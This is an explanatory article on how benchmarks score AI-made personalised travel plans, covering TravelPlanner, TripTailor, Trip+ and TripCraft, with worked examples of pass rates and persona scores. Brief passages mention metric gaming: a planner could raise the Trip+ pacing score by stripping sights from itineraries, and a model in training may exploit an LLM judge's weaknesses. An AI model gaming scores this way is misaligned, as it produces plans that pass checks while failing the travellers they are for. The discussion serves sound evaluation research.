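# Evaluating Personalised Plans Made by AI Agents

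## What makes a plan good for one person

Evaluations of personalised plans measure whether a plan from an AI system suits the person who asked for it. The plan might be a holiday itinerary, a week of dinners or a training schedule, though most published work deals with travel. *PDEU-Bench* (2026), a set of 214 planning tasks, is unusual because it covers 12 everyday domains. Most earlier tests of this kind cover only one, such as shopping, healthcare or sport.

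An evaluator has three questions to answer about a travel plan. The first is whether anyone could carry it out. Nobody could if it includes a Monday visit to a museum that closes on Mondays, or a 9:40 train that does not exist. The second is whether the plan is sensible for most people. Hardly anyone would want to cross the city four times to see things that are next door to each other. The third is whether the plan suits the person who will follow it, since a plan can be possible and sensible but still wrong for that person.

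Researchers usually use "feasibility" for whether anyone could carry out a plan. There are no settled names for the other two questions, whether the plan makes good sense and whether it fits the person. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from real Chinese itineraries, calls these "rationality" and "personalization". *From Feasibility to Desirability* (Dev, Sen and colleagues, 2026) uses "desirability" for both.

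A single score can hide how poorly a plan suits the person it was made for. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on travel requests from people with written profiles and scored different aspects of the plans separately. The strongest planner, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.88 out of 1 for feasibility and 0.90 for meeting explicit requirements, but 0.64 for meeting softer expectations that followed from the traveller's profile. It scored 0.51 when other language models played the traveller and rated the experience. The average of the four, 0.73, doesn't show that most of the plans were executable but exhausting. Comfort and pace scored lowest of the soft preferences, at 0.39, and 99% of the model's valid plans had at least one pacing fault. That rate could mean either that the model packs nearly every day too tightly or that the pacing rule is stricter than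 most travellers would be.

### Agents, benchmarks and the missing answer key

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on a large amount of text to interpret and produce language. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define an AI agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment, in pursuit of goals and with little or no human oversight. However, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the term has no widely accepted definition. For travel, an LLM agent is a language model connected to software that lets it look things up and act on what it finds. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, an early and influential travel benchmark, gave their agents six search tools and a closed database of almost four million records, nearly all of them flights.

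A benchmark is a standard test for comparing such systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a task and a metric, which together stand for a phenomenon people care about. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the task is a set of school word problems, the metric is whether the final answer matches the stored one, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Of the 445 LLM benchmarks the paper reviewed, 81.3% used this kind of exact matching for at least part of the score, while only 17.1% used a language model as judge and 13.0% used human ratings.

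Agents change things as well as giving answers, and a program can often inspect those changes. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, bases success on the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the evaluation checks whether the reservation exists in the database. Code can be checked in the same way. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a reported bug from a real software project, and its repair passes if the failing tests now succeed and nothing else breaks.

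Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, applied the idea to 1,000 desktop tasks. Once the agent stops, small programs inspect the files, settings and databases behind the screen, with about seven checks per task, and the score is the fraction of checks that pass. These programs agreed with human reviewers more closely than a language model did as judge, especially where success hung on details that no screenshot shows. Where a checkable end state exists, then, there is good reason to check it with code. (Even so, the key can be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy, reached a better solution for the user, and failed.)

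Anthropic's guide suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a good test task is one where two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. Two travel agents judging a trip plan would agree that a museum is shut on Mondays, but they have no reason to agree that four sights in a day is too many until they know who is going.

The evaluator also can't score a plan by checking whether it matches a stored model itinerary. Suppose a city has thirty sights worth seeing and a traveller has time for six. There are 593,775 ways to choose the six, even before ordering them or picking restaurants, and many of those choices would make a pleasant trip. Shen and colleagues note that one request in their data can have several high-quality itineraries, so a script that compares a generated plan with a particular real one would be unfair to the planner. Xie and colleagues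 did have people write a plan for each of TravelPlanner's 1,225 requests, but those plans serve only to show that each request has at least one solution. The scoring script checks a new plan against a list of conditions, regardless of whether it resembles the human plan.

### Two travellers, two plans

Suppose two people ask an agent, in the same words, to plan a three-day trip to the same city on the same budget. The agent has two plans to offer.

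- Plan A has four sights a day, twelve in all, and a different restaurant every evening.
- Plan B has two sights a day, six in all, with dinner at a favourite restaurant on the first evening and again on the last.

Plans A and B are both feasible and under budget. The brisk traveller prefers Plan A and would feel that Plan B wasted half the trip. The slow traveller prefers Plan B and would be worn out by the second afternoon of Plan A.

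A score that depends only on the plan and the request cannot be right for both travellers. Their requests are identical, so each plan gets the same score for both of them. If Plan A scores higher, the score is wrong for the slow traveller; if Plan B scores higher, it is wrong for the brisk one; and if the plans tie, it misses a real preference in both. This is true whether the score comes from a program, a panel of experts or a very capable language model, because the plan and the request don't show how the travellers differ.

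The size of the error also follows from this argument. Let q be the share of people sending this request who prefer Plan A. On this pair of plans, a person-blind score can agree with at most the larger of q and 1 − q. If nine people in ten prefer A, a score that favours A is right for 90% of them and wrong for the other 10%, however much data anyone collects. If tastes split evenly, any person-blind score is right for only half. Person-blind scores therefore work well for things on which people agree, such as not wanting to wait two hours outside a locked museum, but not for matters like pace and familiarity, where people differ.

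Travellers differ in whether they want to return to familiar places. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents. Two of the travellers were each planning to revisit a city. One wanted to go back to places that would "make me reminisce", while the other preferred to avoid the areas she had explored before. When AI tools recommended familiar places, the two reacted in opposite ways.

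In practice, a score that ignores who the plan is for may even favour one of the two plans. TravelPlanner has a rule that a trip should not repeat a restaurant, and Shen and colleagues kept that rule in TripTailor. Plan B breaks it with a second dinner at the same restaurant. That dinner is half the slow traveller's reason for going, but a checker built on the rule would still mark it as a mistake.

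The three questions also overlap, and researchers classify the same matter differently. Dev and colleagues, who built an itinerary planner for a phone app, let the user choose a relaxed, balanced or packed pace. The choice limits the active hours in each day, and a plan that exceeds the limit counts as infeasible. Plan A could therefore be feasible for the brisk traveller and infeasible for the slow one, although the museums and trains are the same for both. This is sensible for an app, but it means that "feasibility" in their results includes some of what Shen and colleagues would call personalization, so the two figures measure different things.

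### Where an evaluator can learn about the person

The score should therefore depend on the person as well as on the plan and the request. The evaluator then needs evidence of what the person likes, which can come from four sources.

The most obvious evidence of what would make a plan good for someone is their request, but people leave out whatever they take for granted or cannot put into words. As one traveller told Sun and colleagues, "sometimes I don't know what I am trying to ask".

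A traveller profile describes the user to the planner, the judge or both, but it covers only the tastes its author thought to include. Chen and colleagues wrote 11 templates for Trip+, covering details such as the travelling party, budget, mobility, pace and interests, and derived hidden scoring rules from each.

Good travel agents ask about past behaviour. One travel agent in the interviews heard a client describe a memorable dinner in Paris and concluded that food should matter in the next trip too. But past behaviour shows only a person's habits, not the details of the present occasion. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this gap, using a simulated phone with 3,051 logged events from the life of one invented user. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log identifies the restaurant but not the hour or the number of guests, so the agent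 has to ask. Habits also change. A user whose log shows years of window seats may have chosen the aisle every time in recent months.

The results, from October 2026, show that an agent can be much better at carrying out a task than at fitting it to the user. Claude Opus 5, the best of seven agents, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but met every criterion on only 47.7% of the tasks. Part of that gap arises because tasks had about five criteria on average, and missing one meant failing the task. It is fairer to compare the 91.6% with the agent's 69.4% on choices that depended on the user. On those choices, it scored 76.3% when the log contained the answer and 51.3% when only the user could provide it.

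The last of the four is the person's own verdict on the finished plan, which is closest to what an evaluator wants to know. The evaluator can get it only after the plan exists, and it takes someone's time. The person may also change their mind about an itinerary once they are on the trip.

These sources can also contradict each other. The brisk traveller may say in the request that they have a sprained ankle this month, while their profile and ten years of history both suggest Plan A. Ning and colleagues include such cases in their benchmark and score them by the rule that the current instruction takes priority.

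### Constraints, judges and what a score is worth

The evaluator has to turn any evidence about the person into a measurement. The simplest tool is a constraint, a condition that a program can check as met or not met. A hard constraint is a requirement the user has stated, such as a budget limit or a room that allows pets. A commonsense constraint is a rule assumed to hold for every user, such as a ban on repeated restaurants. Benchmarks then report a pass rate, the share of these constraints that a plan meets.

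Soft preferences are harder to handle. A soft preference is something a user would like more or less of, but will trade against other things. The slow traveller likes short days, but might accept a third sight if it were across the road from the hotel. A program can check a limit such as "no more than two sights a day", but that limit would reject the third sight even if the traveller would accept it.

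When a quality is hard to assess with a cut-off, evaluators use judges, who may be people or language models instructed to score plans (LLM judges). In pointwise judging, a judge scores one plan at a time, say from 1 to 5, while in pairwise judging, the judge chooses the better of two plans. A pointwise score gives some indication of how good a plan is, but it depends on what each judge thinks a 4 means. A pairwise choice avoids that problem but doesn't record how much better the chosen plan is, so the slow traveller's strong preference for Plan B looks the same as a slight one.

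Comparisons can also be used to train a reward model, which learns from many pairwise choices to score the quality of any single plan. Dev and colleagues collected 2,519 choices between complete itineraries and trained a small reward model on them. Some of its inputs combine the user's chosen pace with features of the schedule, such as the number of sights, so a dense plan ranks higher for a user who picked "packed" than for one who picked "relaxed". In the example, the model can rank Plan A first for the brisk traveller and Plan B first for the slow one, provided each has set their pace honestly.

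How useful these numbers are depends on their reliability, which is how closely repeated or parallel measurements agree, and their validity, which is how well a score measures what its makers say it measures. Validity is harder to establish because suitability for a person is what social scientists call a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the term as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, as one can measure height. The evaluator has only indirect signs of it, each with some error from a confusing question or a tired judge.

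A measurement can easily be reliable without being valid. A program that counts the sights in a plan will always return twelve for Plan A and six for Plan B, but using that count to measure quality gives the wrong answer for the slow traveller. Judges can also disagree without either being wrong. Dev and colleagues had two people judge the same 50 pairs of itineraries, and they chose the same plan in 39. The other 11 pairs are error if the aim is to measure how good a plan is for people in general, but some of them may reflect real differences in taste, which matter when measuring how well a plan suits one person. Evaluators could investigate this by showing each judge the same pairs again a week later and checking which disagreements recur.

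## Checking plans against rules shared by everyone

Travel benchmarks usually begin by checking plans against rules, partly because a program can do this and give the same plan the same score every time. TravelPlanner, which Xie and colleagues released in February 2024, set the pattern for later benchmarks.

### How TravelPlanner scores a plan

Xie and colleagues created 1,225 requests by randomly choosing a departure city, a destination and dates, adding some requirements, and having GPT-4 write the result as a request in ordinary English. A three-day trip goes to one city, a five-day trip to two and a seven-day trip to three. Easy requests are mostly for one traveller and set only a budget. Medium requests are for groups and add one requirement, such as Italian food or a room that allows pets, and hard requests add three. The team split the requests into 45 for training, 180 for validation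 and 1,000 for the final test. Most researchers compare their methods on the validation set.

The agent plans from a closed database, and anything in the plan that isn't in the database counts as made up. Much of the database is itself invented. The flights come from real records for March 2022, but each price is the distance multiplied by a random number between 0.2 and 0.5. Xie and colleagues took real restaurants and Airbnb listings, assigned them to random cities, and gave the restaurants random cuisines and the rooms random rules about pets and parties. In the sample plan that the models receive as a guide, a visitor to Charlotte stays in an "Affordable Spacious Refurbished Room in Bushwick!", which is a neighbourhood of Brooklyn. The data can still be used to test whether an agent can keep to a budget, but not whether a restaurant or a district would suit a particular traveller.

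The test has two modes. In two-stage mode, the agent has to search the database before it plans. In sole-planning mode, it receives the relevant records at the start and only has to plan.

The agent writes its plan in prose, which a script can't check directly, so GPT-4-Turbo first copies each day's transport, meals, attractions and accommodation into fixed fields. *TREK* (2026), a later travel benchmark, criticises this step because the score then depends on the extraction as well as on the plan. If GPT-4-Turbo leaves out a hotel that was in the plan, the agent loses marks for missing accommodation. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), which uses TravelPlanner to train agents, still uses a model to format each plan before the script checks it.

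The script then checks eight commonsense constraints:

- Everything in the plan exists in the database.
- The plan leaves out no key information, such as where to sleep.
- Each day's activities are in that day's city.
- The route between cities is reasonable.
- No restaurant appears twice.
- No attraction appears twice.
- The means of transport don't conflict, as they would if the trip combined flights with the traveller's own car.
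- Each stay lasts at least the minimum number of nights for that accommodation.

It also checks up to five types of hard constraint: budget, room type, room rules, cuisine and means of transport.

Most of the commonsense constraints describe what any trip needs, but the two bans on repetition describe a common preference. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people may define common sense differently, and that their list rests on "the authors' consensus".

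They report two pass rates for each group of constraints. Let P be the set of plans and C(p) the set of constraints that apply to plan p. Then:

Micro pass rate = (number of constraints in C(p) that p meets, summed over P) ÷ (number of constraints in C(p), summed over P)

Macro pass rate = (number of plans in P that meet every constraint in C(p)) ÷ (number of plans in P)

The headline figure is the final pass rate, which is the share of plans that meet every constraint in both groups.

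Consider how Plans A and B would score. Suppose that all 13 constraints apply and that Plan B, with its second dinner at the same restaurant, breaks only the rule about restaurants. Plan A meets 13 out of 13 and passes. Plan B meets 12 out of 13, or 92.3%, on the micro measure but gets 0 on the macro measure, although the slow traveller prefers it. If the two groups are separate, as in TravelPlanner, Plan B gets 7/8 for common sense and 5/5 for the hard constraints, and it still fails overall. (No real request involves all 13, since even the hard ones set only a budget and three other requirements. With 12 constraints, Plan B would get 11/12 and fail in the same way.)

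Every constraint also carries the same weight. A plan whose only fault is a hotel that doesn't exist would leave the traveller without a room for the night, yet it would get 12/13 and 0, the same scores as a plan whose only fault is a second dinner the traveller welcomes.

The macro measure is strict partly because a plan must meet every constraint to pass. In sole-planning mode, GPT-4-Turbo met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints on the test requests. If it had an independent 80.6% chance of meeting each of the eight constraints, about 18% of its plans would meet all of them. The actual figure was 15.2%. A very low final pass rate can therefore come from plans that meet most of the constraints.

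### From 0.6% to 99.9%

When Xie and colleagues published the benchmark, GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the test requests in two-stage mode and 4.4% in sole-planning mode. In sole-planning mode, which is easier, it repeated a restaurant in about one plan in ten but broke the minimum-stay rule in about two out of three.

The first large gain came from letting the model revise its plans. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes a method in which a language model drafts a plan, separate checkers called critics find faults in it, and the model revises it. To apply the method to TravelPlanner, the researchers turned the benchmark's constraints into critics. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) reports tests on the 180 validation requests in sole-planning mode, for which Shen and colleagues give a pass rate of 20.6%. Stronger models benefited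 more from the criticism. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), ten rounds of criticism raised GPT-4o's pass rate by about 16 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 21.

In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the language model translate the request into code and left the planning to a formal solver. The code states each condition exactly, such as that a three-day trip must start on the first day and end on the third. Given enough time, the solver either finds a plan that meets all the conditions or proves that none exists. With Claude 3 Opus as the translator, the method passed 93.9% of the test requests. With GPT-4 and an extra step that first summarised the request in a fixed format, it passed 97.0%. By comparison, OpenAI's o1-preview, then the strongest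 reasoning model, passed 10.0% of the validation requests on its own and 65% with LLM-Modulo. The solver method requires people to write worked examples showing how to express each type of condition, which Hao and colleagues admit is slow to do from scratch.

*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, January 2025) describes a system that passes almost every TravelPlanner request without a solver. It drafts several plans and scores them with a modified copy of the benchmark's evaluation code, which also describes each fault in words. A language model uses these comments to repair and combine the better drafts, and the cycle repeats for up to 800 drafts. Gemini 1.5 Flash passed 5.6% of the validation requests in a single attempt and 95.6% with this search, at an average cost of 29 cents per request. When the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro was used for the requests that Flash failed,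 the system passed all 180 validation requests and 999 of the 1,000 test requests.

Researchers still use TravelPlanner in 2026, often with small or older models, and their scores are lower. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) split the work into transport, accommodation, meals and attractions, and planned these in parallel under a shared budget. It reached 91.67% in two-stage mode and 94.44% in sole-planning mode on the validation requests. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reached 52.65% on the test requests with a model of only 8 billion parameters.

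| Method | Date | Requests | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, two-stage (Xie and colleagues) | February 2024 | Test | 0.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, sole-planning (Xie and colleagues) | February 2024 | Test | 4.4% |
| LLM-Modulo (*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*) | May 2024 | Validation | 20.6% |
| GPT-4 with a formal solver (Hao and colleagues) | 2024 | Test | 97.0% |
| Search guided by the checker (Lee and colleagues) | January 2025 | Test | 99.9% |
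| Small model with several agents (*HiMAP-Travel*) | March 2026 | Test | 52.65% |
| Parallel planning, sole-planning (Yuan and colleagues) | April 2026 | Validation | 94.44% |

These figures come from different modes, models and sets of requests, so small differences between them mean little. Even the same method can give different results. When Yuan and colleagues re-ran the solver method on the validation requests, it passed 85.0%, but Hao and colleagues had reported 93.3%.

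### What solving TravelPlanner proved

The rise to 99.9% showed that a language model with the right help can satisfy a long list of known conditions at once. This is an achievement, since a traveller with a fixed budget and a dog needs a plan that respects both. But most of the gain came from letting the system consult a copy of the checker while it worked, so the result doesn't show that the models themselves had become 99.9% reliable as planners. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, o1-preview scored only 11.7% in a single attempt.

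The checker's comments mattered more than the number of attempts. When Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote up to 800 separate plans without learning from its mistakes, it solved 55.6% of the validation requests. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because some rules, such as the ban on repeated restaurants, don't appear in the request, so a planner can learn them only from the feedback. When they removed parts of their system and restored them one at a time, adding the written comments raised the pass rate from 76.1% to 91.1%.

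If such a system were given Plan B, the checker would report a repeated restaurant, and the model would book the last dinner somewhere else. Plan B's final score would rise from 0 to 1, but the slow traveller would lose half the reason for the trip. A budget rule does not have this side effect, because the traveller asked for that rule. The damage comes from rules that the benchmark's designers added on the traveller's behalf, and it gets worse as the planner gets better at following them.

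No one could have asked the traveller either, because TravelPlanner's requests don't come from real people. Every request can also be met, because Xie and colleagues set each budget to match the cost of the human-written plan. Real requests can be impossible to meet, and a good agent should explain why. The solver method can help because it identifies the conflicting conditions. Hao and colleagues tested this on 12 TravelPlanner requests they had altered to be impossible, with five simulated users. One user accepted every suggestion, and the other four each refused to give up a particular requirement. On average across the five users, the system found an acceptable change and a workable plan within 20 rounds of suggestions in 91.7% of cases.

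The clean database also makes the task easier. According to *VeriTrip* (2026), TravelPlanner and several of its successors don't require agents to find and verify facts on messy web pages. An agent that reads a database accurately may still rely on an outdated blog post for opening hours.

TravelPlanner's pass rate also can't measure improvements in personal fit, however large, because none of the benchmark's 13 types of constraint refers to a user profile. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark with GPT-4o and added a separate score for personalisation. That score averaged 40% when the planner saw only the request and 87% when it also saw a profile of the user. The size of the gain is uncertain because GPT-4o both made the plans and judged them.

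### Passing the rules and beating a real plan

TripTailor lets researchers compare rule-following with a broader judgement of quality. Shen and colleagues drew nearly 4,000 highly rated itineraries, covering 40 cities, from Chinese online travel agencies and set aside 703 for testing. The database holds 5,622 attractions, 89,224 hotels, 422,120 restaurants, and train and flight timetables.

The itineraries are only partly records of trips that people took. Shen and colleagues assigned each one a random departure city and date, added transport, and filled in missing meals with restaurants near the sights. They then used a language model to tidy the text and another prompt to turn each itinerary into a traveller's request. Any comparison therefore favours the real itinerary, because the request describes what that itinerary already contains.

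A plan passes if it meets seven rules. It must be complete, use only places in the database, and not repeat a restaurant or an attraction. Meal prices, the length of each visit and the total cost must also stay within set limits. The final pass rate is the share of plans that meet all seven rules. The final surpassing rate is the share of plans that pass and also beat the real itinerary, as judged by either LLMs or a trained reward model. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the share of passing plans that beat the real itinerary.

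| Planner | Final pass rate | Final surpassing rate | Share of passing plans that surpass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 7.5% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.4% | 7.8% | 54% |
| o1-mini | 18.3% | 9.4% | 51% |
| Workflow by Shen and colleagues | 63.3% | 16.2% | 26% |

GPT-4o's plans satisfy the rules about 1.5 times as often as DeepSeek-V3's, but the two models' plans surpass the real itinerary equally often. Someone comparing the models only by pass rate would conclude that GPT-4o is clearly better.

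The workflow runs the smaller GPT-4o mini through a fixed sequence of steps. It chooses the transport first, ranks attractions by the user's preferences, and then finds nearby restaurants and a central hotel. Its plans pass almost three times as often as GPT-4o's but surpass the real itinerary only about twice as often, so many of the additional passing plans are no better than the real itinerary. The workflow still helped the small model, which had a final surpassing rate of only 1.0% when prompted directly.

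The figures in the last column of the table are uncertain. DeepSeek-V3's 54% is based on only about 101 passing plans, so sampling error alone could move it by ten points either way. Each planner's passing plans also came from a different set of requests, and some requests may have been easier to win. The judges add more noise because they often disagree. The LLM judges preferred 22.5% of DeepSeek-V3's plans to the real ones and only 12.9% of GPT-4o's, but the reward model put GPT-4o slightly ahead, at 22.3% to 20.8%. The LLM judges were DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o themselves. A plan also needs approval from only one type of judge, so it has two chances to win by mistake.

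The same figures show that the LLM judges often preferred plans that broke a rule. They preferred 22.5% of DeepSeek-V3's plans, but at most 7.8% of its plans can have both won and passed, so at least 65% of the preferred plans broke a rule. Shen and colleagues argue that a plan slightly over budget can still be excellent and that travel constraints should be flexible, which would explain some of these cases. In others, the judges may have missed a real fault, such as a restaurant that doesn't exist. The published totals don't show how many cases are of each kind.

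### What people ask a travel planner for

TravelPlanner and TripTailor both assume that users give a fairly detailed list of requirements, but in practice many don't. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 300,000 requests that people made in one month to the travel company Trip.com's planning application. In 39.3% of them, the user gave only a destination and the length of the trip. Another 38.3% were written in the user's own words, and only 22.4% used the application's checklist of preferences.

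These shares come from one company's application, and a different form would probably lead people to enter different things. Even so, they suggest that most requests are unlike the standard benchmark request. A minimal request states no budget or cuisine to check, so a score like TravelPlanner's would depend entirely on the commonsense constraints, which are the same for everyone. Such a score can show that the plan works, but it reflects nothing specific to this user.

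Free-form requests have the opposite problem. Users wrote about meetings they had to attend, listed attractions day by day, or asked for a Harry Potter trail. A program can check that the traveller reaches a meeting on time once someone has written that requirement as a rule, but it can't easily check whether a trail would please a Harry Potter fan. When Qu and colleagues ranked planners by rules alone, the result was close to their full ranking for minimal requests but unrelated to it for free-form ones.

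Planners built around formal rules also did poorly on these requests. Qu and colleagues tested two solver-based systems that used GPT-5.4, a far newer model than the one used in the solver method that had nearly completed TravelPlanner. On minimal requests, 58.0% of one system's outputs and 37.1% of the other's met the basic requirements for format and factual accuracy. On free-form requests, these figures fell to 1.8% and 12.8%. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to the systems treating vague wishes as hard constraints, which can leave no plan that satisfies them all.

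### Where rules work well

Rules are still the best way to catch many of the faults that ruin trips. *TravelEval* (2026) measures several of these directly. Its fictitious attraction rate is the share of recommended attractions that don't exist, so one invented sight among Plan A's twelve gives 8.3%. Another measure adds up the size of the error in each listed cost and divides by the true total. Suppose a plan lists a $300 hotel at $250 and $100 of meals at $150. A person skimming the plan would probably check only the total, which is correct at $400, but the measure gives an error of 25% because the two mistakes don't cancel out.

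The exact wording of a rule determines which errors it detects. *TravelEval* counts a breach of opening hours only if the attraction is closed for the whole visit. A two-hour visit that begins ten minutes before closing time would therefore not be counted, although the traveller would see very little.

Some qualities are better reported as measurements than tested against a cut-off. Shen and colleagues calculated the average straight-line distance between consecutive stops, which was 7.3 kilometres in the real itineraries and more than 17 in those from the three main models they tested. They set no pass mark because no single distance would suit every trip. The comparison still shows that the models placed stops much farther apart, a fault most travellers would care about, and it needs only coordinates and a few lines of code.

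Newer models still produce plans with such faults. Qu and colleagues put every plan through eight rule-based checks before considering its quality. These include whether place names are real, opening hours are respected and events are in a possible order. On minimal requests, 82.2% of GPT-5.4's plans passed the four format checks, and 92.0% of those also passed the four commonsense checks. About a quarter of the plans therefore failed at least one check, even though GPT-5.4 had been given all the necessary flight, hotel and attraction information in advance.

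Checks written in code also use so little computing power that they can run constantly. The search by Lee and colleagues could check as many as 800 drafts for a single request, more than any panel of travellers would read. When Qu and colleagues trained their own planner, they scored its attempts with only the rule-based part of their measure, because a model in training may learn to exploit the weaknesses of an LLM judge.

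The results are repeatable as long as the plan reaches the checker intact. *TREK* avoids the extraction problem by using no language model in its scoring. It also includes, for each request, a human-verified plan that earns the maximum score. This guards against errors in the checker, because if a plan known to be good loses points, the fault is in the code or the data.

Rules are also easy to audit. The slow traveller may never learn why a judge gave Plan B 3 out of 5, but anyone can trace a script's score of 0 to the ban on repeated restaurants. They can then ask whether the ban makes sense for this traveller and score the plan again without it.

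## Turning one person's preferences into checks

If a ban on repeated restaurants is wrong for the slow traveller, the obvious remedy is to write better rules that vary from person to person. Research on travel planning has moved this way. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (Gao and Wu, 2026) describes how benchmarks that tested only feasibility gave way to ones that also score preferences and personal fit. Most of the newer checks still run as code.

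### Graded scores alongside pass-or-fail rules

A pass-or-fail rule treats a near miss like a disaster. Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues (2025), in *TripCraft*, kept such rules to test whether a plan is feasible, but added five scores that rise and fall by degrees. Their benchmark has 1,000 requests for trips in the United States, each with a short persona. The persona gives the traveller's type (laid-back or adventure seeker), purpose, spending habits and favourite surroundings, such as beaches or mountains. The five scores measure:

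- how close each meal comes to a typical time and length
- how well the length and number of attraction visits match what is typical for that type of traveller
- how near each place is to a public transport stop
- how closely the order of stops follows a human-written plan for the same request
- how similar the names of the places are to the words in the persona.

The typical values come from plans that 25 graduate students wrote for the benchmark. In their three-day plans, the midpoint of dinner was at 8:44 p.m. on average, and the meal lasted about an hour and a quarter. The meal score falls along a bell curve as a meal's timing moves away from these averages. If the peak of the curve counts as 1, a dinner from 8:00 to 9:15 scores almost 1, and one from 6:00 to 7:15 scores about 0.26. The meal score doesn't use the persona, so a plan with dinner at six scores poorly even if the traveller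 likes to eat then.

The attraction score does use the persona. For each plan, it is the average over all attractions of:

exp(−(d − μ)² ÷ 2σ²) × λⁿe^(−λ) ÷ n!

The first part compares the length of the visit, d, with the expected length, μ, which is longer for laid-back travellers. It equals 1 when d and μ match. The second part is the Poisson probability of visiting n attractions in a day when the average is λ. In the students' three-day plans, λ was 1.24 for laid-back travellers and 1.91 for adventure seekers.

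Suppose that the slow traveller is laid-back, the brisk one is an adventure seeker, and every visit has exactly the expected length. The first part of the formula is then 1, and the second part gives the highest score each plan could get:

| Traveller | Plan A (four sights a day) | Plan B (two sights a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (laid-back) | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Brisk (adventure seeker) | 0.08 | 0.27 |

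Plan B wins for both travellers, although the brisk one would feel that it wasted half the trip. This is probably because the students' averages include travel days. In one student's sample plan, the traveller arrives on the first evening, sees three attractions on the second day and flies home on the third morning. The plan averages one attraction a day, even though its only full day is busy.

The table also shows that the scores are hard to interpret. A perfect plan with one attraction a day would score only 0.36 for a laid-back traveller, so GPT-4o's averages of 0.006 to 0.017 are not as bad as they look.

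The persona score is the most direct attempt to measure personal fit. An older language model, BERT, converts each part of the persona and each place name into a list of numbers called an embedding. The score is the average similarity between them:

Persona score = (1 ÷ MN) × Σⱼ Σᵢ cos(pⱼ, qᵢ)

Here pⱼ is the embedding of one of the M parts of the persona, qᵢ is the embedding of one of the N place names, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The score uses only the name of each place, so a loud nightclub called Serenity might score higher for "relaxation" than a quiet garden named after its founder. The score also doesn't account for time, so it can't detect a plan that is too full.

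The results give little reason to trust the persona score. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested three models on three trip lengths, with two versions of the prompt, and all 18 average persona scores fell between 0.46 and 0.53. Phi-4-mini scored highest, though its plans met the fewest commonsense constraints. It may have chosen the most suitable places and arranged them badly, but scores that vary so little are weak evidence for that.

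### Preferences as quantities to maximise or minimise

*ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for a typical value by treating a soft preference as a quantity to maximise or minimise, such as the number of attractions or the time spent on local transport. It compares plans on these quantities only if the plans meet every constraint, so a planner can't make up for including a hotel that doesn't exist by reducing travel time.

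One test used 50 easy requests and a planner that combines a language model with a search program. Telling the model about a preference in ordinary words improved the plans on five of the six preferences tested. The plans got worse on the sixth, a preference for short journeys to restaurants.

This method suits preferences that run in one direction, as a preference for cheaper hotels usually does. Pace is different, because most people like a certain number of attractions a day. "Maximise attractions" ranks Plan A higher for the brisk traveller, but it would rank a plan with eight sights a day higher still. "Minimise attractions" doesn't help the slow traveller, because it would favour a plan with no attractions.

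### Rules derived from a traveller profile

Trip+, the June 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, sets different thresholds for different people. Its 11 profile templates include a young backpacker, a three-generation family and a slow-paced senior. For each task, the benchmark draws a set of details from one template, such as "relaxed pace" or "avoids expensive meals". The planner receives these details but not the rules they activate or the thresholds in those rules.

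Each rule gives a plan 1 for a clear match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a clear mismatch. One of the pacing rules looks at the busiest day of the trip:

| Preferred pace | Scores 1 | Scores 0.5 | Scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | Up to 3 attractions | 4 | 5 or more |
| Moderate | Up to 4 | 5 or 6 | 7 or more |
| Dense | Up to 6 | 7 or 8 | 9 or more |

For the slow traveller, Plan A scores 0.5 and Plan B scores 1. This is the right order, which no rule in TravelPlanner could produce. For the brisk traveller, both plans score 1, because the rule sets a maximum for each pace but no minimum and so never penalises a plan for being too empty. The other pacing rules, such as those on the length of the day and the time it ends, have the same bias. A planner could raise its pacing score by removing sights from every itinerary, even for people who asked for a dense one. Rules that count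 sights matching the traveller's interests might limit this, but they give the planner no reason to keep further sights once the plan has enough matches.

The rules can change during a conversation. Trip+ has 153 conversations with 570 user messages in all, and keeps a hidden list of the preferences in force after each message. If the brisk traveller mentions a sprained ankle in the second message, the evaluator can add a rule about walking and drop the old one about pace, whereas an evaluator using a fixed profile would still reward a plan that no longer suits the traveller.

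Chen and colleagues sort the rules into four families: comfort and pace, transport convenience, budget and value, and interests. They average the scores within each family and then average the families:

Family score = sum of the rule scores in the family ÷ number of active rules in the family

Soft-preference score = sum of the family scores ÷ number of families with an active rule

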